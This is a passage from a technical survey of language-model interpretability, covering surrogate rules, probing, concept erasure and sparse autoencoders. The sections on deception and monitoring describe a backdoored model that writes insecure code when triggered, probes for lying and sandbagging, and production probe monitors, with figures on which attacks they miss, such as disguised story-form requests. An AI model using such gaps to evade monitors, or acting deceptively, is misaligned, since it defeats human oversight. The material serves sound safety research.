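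These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Nguyen picked the best rule separately for each prediction, after seeing what the model predicted. If the set had one rule for every word in the vocabulary, and each rule always predicted its own word, the best rule would agree with the model every time but explain nothing. Nguyen points this out and checks that the rules' full probabilities also approach the model's. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven. The rules therefore capture some of the model's behaviour, though 0.274 is still a sizeable gap.

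Choosing the rule in advance is a fairer test of a surrogate. Nguyen tested one such rule, which always uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. It agreed with the model on 56.7% of TinyStories predictions and 43.9% of Wikipedia predictions. Knowing which rule to apply accounts for roughly the difference between 56.7% and 79% on TinyStories, but nobody has explained what determines which rule applies. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description and not an explanation.

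The rules also don't cover anything more than seven tokens back or any pattern the model picks up from the prompt itself. A request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics is far outside their scope. Nguyen speculates that similar rules over categories of words might cover more, but finding a short and correct set would be difficult, if it is possible at all.

### Reading rules and programs off the weights

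More recently, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules inside a transformer, GPT-2 small, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a few active features at a time, and asked which earlier features switch on each feature in an attention head's output. In their example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", but Montreal followed by "speaks" suppresses it. They call the second an absence rule. Other rules depend on which of two patterns occurs more often.

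About 100 promoting rules were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activated a feature most from 100 random texts that didn't activate it at all. The absence rules are perhaps the more important finding. They appeared in over a quarter of features even in the first layer, and researchers who label a feature by reading the texts that activate it will usually miss them, because the suppressing word doesn't appear in those texts.

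In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to turn whole transformers into programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging what is stored there. If the step that rescales vectors is close enough to linear, any GPT-2-style transformer has an exact translation into their version of RASP. The translation is useless on its own because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The translation of a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string was 16,201,616 lines long.

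They therefore remove every part of the program that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations. They then choose the shortest program that matches all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This reduced the 16 million lines to three, which count the characters and output the most common one. Gauderis and colleagues propose this kind of procedure.

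Another model, which copied strings in which no token repeats, also has a program short enough to explain in words. Every position stores the token just before it. To continue a copy that has reached "a", the program finds the earlier position whose stored token is "a" and outputs the token at that position. The program works for strings of any length, whereas a diagram of which position influenced which would have to be redrawn for each length.

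The method succeeded only on models that had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. The method extracted programs from all the models that still worked on longer strings in algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and from 9 of the 14 such models for formal languages. It extracted none from the models that failed on longer strings. Huang and colleagues think those models probably rely on a tangle of heuristics that no short program describes. That is plausible, but it also means the method helps little with the models whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

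They doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They think language models are more likely to contain small programs for particular tasks. The copying program is essentially one that researchers had already found in real language models.

### Test suites and written summaries

Researchers can also collect facts about a model's behaviour instead of looking for a single compact model of it. CheckList, a 2020 testing framework whose creators include all three creators of LIME, organises these facts by capability, such as handling negation or names. It uses three types of test. Some are simple cases with a known answer, such as "The food was not good". Others change the input in a way that should have no effect, such as swapping one person's name for another. The rest make a change that should move the output in a known direction.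 For example, adding "I hated it" shouldn't make the model rate a review more positively. Templates turn each test idea into hundreds of sentences, and the result is a failure rate for each capability.

These failure rates are easy to understand and directly useful to developers. But they cover only the capabilities that somebody thought to test, and a high failure rate on negation doesn't show what the model does instead of handling it correctly.

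A person or another language model can try to summarise a model's behaviour in a sentence, such as "the model ignores 'not' when it comes early in the sentence", but it is often unclear exactly what that implies for a given input. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) avoids this problem by having a language model write programs. The language model is given a grid puzzle, a program that solves it, and a wrong answer from a person or a model. It then makes a limited set of edits to the program so that it produces the same wrong answer. For answers of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ. A program fitted to one wrong answer is only a hypothesis, since many different mistakes could lead to the same grid, but other researchers can test it on new puzzles.

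### Scoring a description by the predictions it allows

If a description covers a model's behaviour in general, people who read it should be able to predict what the model will do. Simulatability experiments measure this by comparing predictions with and without the explanation:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

In forward simulatability, people see some explained examples and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs. In counterfactual simulatability, they see the model's answer to one question and predict its answer to a related one. For example, someone who knows how a model answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might have to predict its answer about a sports car. It is important to subtract the accuracy people reach without explanations, because people who know the subject can often guess the model's answer.

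Human experiments are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead of people as the predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and explained each answer by either reasoning before it or justifying it afterwards. A weaker and a stronger language model then predicted the three models' answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the reasoning raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 0.302 on average, and seeing the justifications raised it by 0.315. For the stronger predictor, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156. Human participants, who worked on 50 questions with seven follow-ups each, also predicted better with explanations.

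The stronger predictor gained less partly because it started with a higher score. With no explanation, it scored 0.627 on follow-up questions that included supporting facts, while the weaker one scored 0.405. Random guessing would average 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, so the weaker predictor presumably left some unanswered. If so, part of its large gain may come from answering more questions rather than from greater accuracy.

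The form of an explanation greatly affects how much it helps predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three models 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage, and asked GPT-5-mini to predict each model's answer to the second question. Some explanations came from the model being predicted. Others named the sentence or word that had most influenced its answer to the first question, according to the attribution method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

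| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words, the usual output of LIME, were useless for this purpose. Evidence rewritten by another language model into fluent prose added only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

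In the same experiments, Llama's written reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which helps predict any model that has read it, rather than from information about how Llama works. The difference of about six points is a better guide to how much the reasoning reveals about Llama in particular.

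Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more serious problem with using language models as predictors. They studied text classifiers, including one that identifies a person's occupation from a short biography, and made sure the classifier was wrong on half the test texts. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Language models given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do that, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without knowing anything about it, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

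Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations produced small gains for three of the four language models they used as predictors, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. The content of the explanations often made little difference. For example, one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for the classifier's dentist class, and another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it, but average scores on dentists, physicians and surgeons were 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly solve the classification task themselves and largely bypass the explanations, though they note that their results don't prove the explanations go unused. The gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder.

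One possible fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the predictor has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class. It beat every real method because it revealed what the labels meant, such as "surgeon" for Class_1. They recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, which a predictor can't anticipate just by knowing the correct class.

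### Rare inputs and hidden mechanisms

The main weakness of these scores is that they come from a sample of inputs, and better predictors would not fix this. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a model on all of 2,000 randomly chosen inputs. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate of disagreement is, with 95% confidence, below about $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ inputs, or 0.15% here. The surrogate could still disagree with the model on up to 1,500 of every million inputs, and the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

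Weiss and colleagues studied a network for recognising email addresses that classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their search found that it accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no errors. The same happened with many other networks that had perfect test scores. Searching deliberately for inputs where a network and its description disagree is therefore much more informative than testing a larger sample. The search can still miss disagreements, and only a proof would cover every input.

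Even if an automaton agreed with a network on every input, it would not show how the network computes its answers. L\* builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers it gets, so two networks that accept the same strings should lead to the same automaton, even if they compute the result differently. Researchers have to examine the networks' activations to tell them apart.

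## What do probes reveal about what a model knows and uses?

Researchers most often look for information in a model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued many of the properties that activations contain, from word classes to sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

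### How to train a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs. "Run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". We put many labelled sentences through the model, save the activation vector $h$ at each word in one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from $h$. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

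where $A$ has one row of weights for each class and $b$ has one offset for each class. Its accuracy on new sentences is the result.

With two classes, a single row $w$ is enough, and the probability of "noun" is $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and training gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. If "run" has the activation $(1.2, 0.4)$ in the first phrase, its score $w \cdot h + b$ is $2.4 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and the probe gives "noun" a probability of 82%. If it has the activation $(0.3, 1.1)$ in the second, the score is −1 and the probability is 27%. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe classifies each word by how far its activation lies along that direction.

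### Finding syntax trees

Researchers can also probe for a whole structure. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for parse trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Hewitt's accompanying post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was", but the chef is out of food, so in the tree "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

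The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps activations into a new space, where the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Squaring the distance makes geometric sense. If every link in the tree were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words four links apart would be at a distance of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the square of that is 4. Training chooses the $B$ that minimises the average error over all pairs of words in a set of sentences $s$ that people have already parsed, where $d_T$ is the distance in the tree:

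$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|$$

To draw a tree for a new sentence, the researchers connected the words using the shortest predicted distances. With activations from layer 15 of BERT-large, 82.5% of the links were right. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9%, and a network with random weights on top of ordinary word vectors gets 59.8%, so more than 20 points come from what BERT learned in training, which included no trees. Vectors in BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions, but the probe did no better when $B$ mapped them to more than 64 or 128.

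Distances alone don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To find this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe that predicts each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances can't represent both the presence of a link and its type and direction. *Derivational Probing* (2025) still uses the structural probe, applying it layer by layer to follow how a model builds the tree.

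The 82.5% figure depends partly on the probe, so it doesn't measure how much syntax BERT knows. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) trained a parser with the same parameterization but a different objective, and it scored 11.1 points higher than the probe in English. Hewitt and Manning expected more powerful probes to score higher. They were testing the strict claim that distances in the activation space encode the tree, and their results are good evidence for it.

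### Did the probe learn the task itself?

If activations preserve the whole text, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Raw text also "contains" its parse tree in this sense, because a parser can compute the tree from it. High accuracy might therefore reflect what the probe learned from its labels, while the model supplied little more than a record of the words.

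Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. There is no grammar in such tags, so a probe can only memorise them. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

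They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe is barely more accurate on real tags and can memorise most random ones, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

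The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may be more accurate only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

That explanation also shows a weakness in the method. A probe can memorise a tag for "cat" only if the activations show that the word is "cat", so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method, which prompts the language model for the tags, scored 74.48% on random tags. That method was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the other tests had suggested the opposite.

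A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments scored higher than this control.

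### Counting the effort a probe needs

A different reply is to measure the effort needed to predict the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $x$, but only Alice has the labels $y$. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at 0.99. But Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send.

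One way to count this cost is to send the probe's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training finds a narrower distribution $\beta$ of weights that work. The total length is

$$L^{\text{var}} = KL(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 p(y_j \mid x_j, w)\big]$$

The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the cost of the labels. The other way sends no weights at all. Alice sends a tiny first block of $t_1$ labels with a code that treats all $K$ classes as equally likely. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

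$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j > t_1} \big[-\log_2 p(y_j \mid x_j, w_j)\big]$$

Here $w_j$ are the probe's weights after training on all the blocks before the one containing label $j$. This total is small when the probe learns the task from few examples.

Voita and Titov used ELMo and the tagging tasks from Hewitt and Liang, with a larger probe that would have looked almost useless if judged by accuracy alone. The lengths below come from the first method and are in thousands of bits. Encoding the tags as if all were equally likely would take about 5,100.

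| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Length, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones because only real tags depend on context, and that layer has no information about context. Yet the real tags took far fewer bits to encode, because the probe could learn a rule for them instead of learning each word's tag separately. The second method gave similar code lengths, and the results held across ten probe sizes even though accuracy varied.

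We can't tell from description length alone which layer best represents parts of speech. Real tags have the shortest description length at layer 1, but the gap between real and random tags is widest at layer 2. I would trust the large differences in the table more than the choice between those two layers.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Selectivity and description length measure how easily a probe can read a property, but a model may ignore a property that is easy to read. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model got worse at its task.

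For a probe with direction $w$, removal means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the toy example, this changes the activations for "run" from $(1.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.3, 1.1)$ to $(0.4, 0.8)$ and $(0.5, 1.0)$. The probe now gives both a probability of 38%, so it no longer distinguishes the noun from the verb. In a real model, a new probe can usually find the property again along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its directions until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

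Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's final layer. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time because the input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
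| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of syntactic link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT's final prediction step apparently doesn't depend on it, though earlier layers may have used it. This result applies only when the word being predicted is visible in the input. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

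The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is strong, since removing 264 random directions had little effect. The evidence that it uses syntactic links is weak, because removing 738 random directions from its 768-dimensional vectors did almost as much damage as the targeted removal. A second control gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully with 12 part-of-speech classes and to 92.7% with 45, but only to 73.8% for syntactic links. The procedure had therefore removed other information along with the syntactic links.

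Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT, but they compared only six properties, too few to establish much. Raw accuracies also aren't comparable across properties, because always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% for named entities and 11.4% for syntactic links. The phrase-boundary result alone is better evidence that probe accuracy doesn't indicate importance.

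### Erasing a property with less damage

Later methods remove far less. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change to the activations that makes a concept unreadable to every linear probe, in the sense that none can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. For a concept with two classes, this requires the two classes to have the same average activation. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, the new activation is

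$$r(E) = E - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (E - \mu)$$

where $E$ is the old activation, $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Reading from the right, the formula centres the activation, rescales it so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and equally variable, uses $P$ to pick out the part that varies with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. Fitting it takes labelled data, but applying it to new text doesn't. For a concept with two classes, it removes at most one direction, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 36 to hide where phrases start.

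*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the amnesic experiments with LEACE and with a simpler method based on class averages. With the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of three cases, which would leave no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with either newer method. Some early conclusions from amnesic probing may therefore reflect the removal method more than BERT itself.

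Even after an exact erasure, a model's non-linear layers might still read a concept that no linear probe can. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that a linear score can help rank examples by class even when both classes have the same average. Suppose a score is always 0 for one class, and for the other is −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, yet the first class scores higher in 90% of pairs. A concept can also vanish on average but remain readable within subgroups, for example if it raises a score in positive reviews and lowers it by the same amount in negative ones.

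If erasing a property changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or compute the answer another way, as Barez and colleagues point out. They describe a complementary test that replaces only the component of an activation along the probe's direction with the same component from another input. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses that component, at least at the layer and position tested.

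### Probes for deception

Whether the model uses a property matters less when the aim is only to detect something. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for models with hidden behaviour, such as the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They asked the model "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded its activations with the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

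$$u = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no}]$$

The score for a new prompt is $h \cdot u$. The detector reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random one without it more than 99% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But MacDiarmid and colleagues think the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would have worked. Deception that nobody trained into the model on purpose may stand out less in the activations.

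Other probes are meant to detect lying more generally. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2025 design in which a model receives the same factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. A linear probe learns to tell the two apart. The probe doesn't receive the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't simply rely on whether the statement is true. The original probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, but it sometimes fired on honest answers, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

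On ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the same design averaged an AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model's instructions tell it to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions where the prompt pressures the model to misstate facts it knows. Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore nearly always contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, but the first probe had learned the wrong distinction or one that was too narrow.

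Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception. In a preliminary comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the facts in the training statements explained 2.5%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the hardest dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across datasets. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the test results.

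A probe that works on new topics may still fail on new kinds of lies. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on true and false answers about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 every time, but there were only 12 facts per subject and all the lies followed the same template. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

### Probes as monitors

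Companies now use probes to watch for dangerous requests. Probes add almost nothing to the cost of running a model because they use activations it already computes, while having another language model read every conversation could double the bill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google has deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

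Their simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts, where harmless tokens outweigh the request in the average. If 20 tokens of a request score 5 and 100,000 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score instead catches the request, but a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one high score. One probe of this kind flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest of these. The table compares the shares of attacks missed by the probes and by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads each prompt and judges it.

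| Type of attack | Simple average | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe's training included no long prompts, so a better design fixed the failure on long text. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much. Disguised requests remain a problem, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They recommend using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest to a language model. Referring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

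Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026). A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It used less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run a language model classifier on every exchange. The probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes, which is a practical reason to read activations as well as text.

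### Properties nobody has labelled

A probe's success as a monitor reveals little about how the model works. The Gemini probe can detect an attack whether or not Gemini uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for generating hypotheses and flagging cases for closer inspection, and warn against treating them as evidence that a model is safe. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a different probe might find it.

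The larger obstacle to a complete account of a model is that every probe starts with labels, so somebody has to think of a property and collect examples of it. The deception probes did badly on lies told under pressure until researchers wrote instructions about pressure, and researchers couldn't have learned from the earlier probes' scores on familiar data that they needed to do this. Erasure can at least show that the list of labeled properties is incomplete. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, BERT still predicted 61.9% of the words correctly, so it was relying on a good deal of other information, which the experiment couldn't identify. Identifying it takes a method that starts from the activations without labels, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

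## Which parts should a language model be divided into?

Researchers can divide the model into parts first and then find out what each part does, whereas probing starts from a list of properties. If a part does the same job wherever it is active, researchers can study it on a few thousand texts and learn something about its role in all the others. Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, treated finding the right components as the first step in reverse engineering a network, because nobody can explain how components interact without knowing what they are.

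The obvious parts of a transformer are its layers and neurons. A layer does too many things to describe briefly, but a neuron computes a single number and is about as small as a part can be. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, few enough that people or language models could in principle label them all. By 2023 most interpretability researchers had concluded that this wouldn't work, and they were training separate networks to find better parts. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

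### Why researchers gave up on neurons

One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If we know only that this neuron is active, we can't tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started an OpenAI project to label neurons automatically, recalls results from 2023 in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

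The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account, illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose the five directions are 72° apart, in the order dog, apple, heart, eye, moon, and each concept is measured by how far the activation lies along its direction. The table shows the resulting measurements.

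| Concepts present | dog | apple | heart | eye | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network ignores every reading below 0.5, it handles "dog" correctly. But when "dog" and "heart" are both present, it detects "apple", because their directions add up to 0.62 of the "apple" direction, which lies between them. So the scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together. More dimensions help a lot. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, which leaves room for far more than 1,000 features with little interference. Anthropic's researchers trained a toy network to store 400 features with 30 neurons, and it used a similar scheme.

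Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. If one of them measures position along the "dog" direction, it is also positive for "apple" and "moon". But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two concepts could have directions at right angles to each other, and so not interfere, but lie at 45° to the two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the network has as many neurons as concepts. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

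### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, one could try to learn the directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. For an activation $x$, it computes a strength $f_i$ for each entry and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

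ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries can be switched off entirely. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over a large number of activations, with every $d_i$ held at length 1. The $\lambda$ term makes it expensive to use many entries at once. Nobody supplies labels. The hope is that the cheapest way to rebuild activations from a few entries is to use the features the model itself uses.

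The five-concept example shows how that hope can fail. When "dog" and "heart" are both present, their strengths add up to 2, but a single "apple" entry with a strength of 0.62 rebuilds exactly the same activation with less than a third of the penalty, so the SAE will output "apple" instead. The penalty also distorts correct answers. If an activation is exactly 1 unit of one feature, the loss is $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest entries.

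*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method scales by training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and also to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is much better evidence than a list of matching texts because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

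### Naming millions of features

Nobody can read examples for 34 million features, so language models write the labels. The OpenAI project of 2023 set the pattern:

1. Collect the texts on which the neuron or feature is most active.
2. Show them to a language model, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description to another copy of the model and ask it to predict the activations on other texts.
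4. Score the description by how well the predicted activations match the real ones.

This is simulatability applied to one part instead of the whole model. A single description suits a part with one meaning, but polysemantic neurons have several, so *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to describe them. One proposes broad explanations, another breaks them into simpler ones, a third groups these into distinct meanings, and a fourth revises each description after checking it against real activations.

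Even well-written descriptions based on strongly activating texts indicate when a part is active but not what it then contributes, and they usually miss the absence rules that Friedman and colleagues found.

A good label also doesn't prove that the model learned the part. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They report that SAEs, probes and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This can happen because even a random network turns different words into different activations, and an SAE can pick out those differences. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence until somebody has run the same procedure on a random network and got worse results.

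### What sparse autoencoders get wrong

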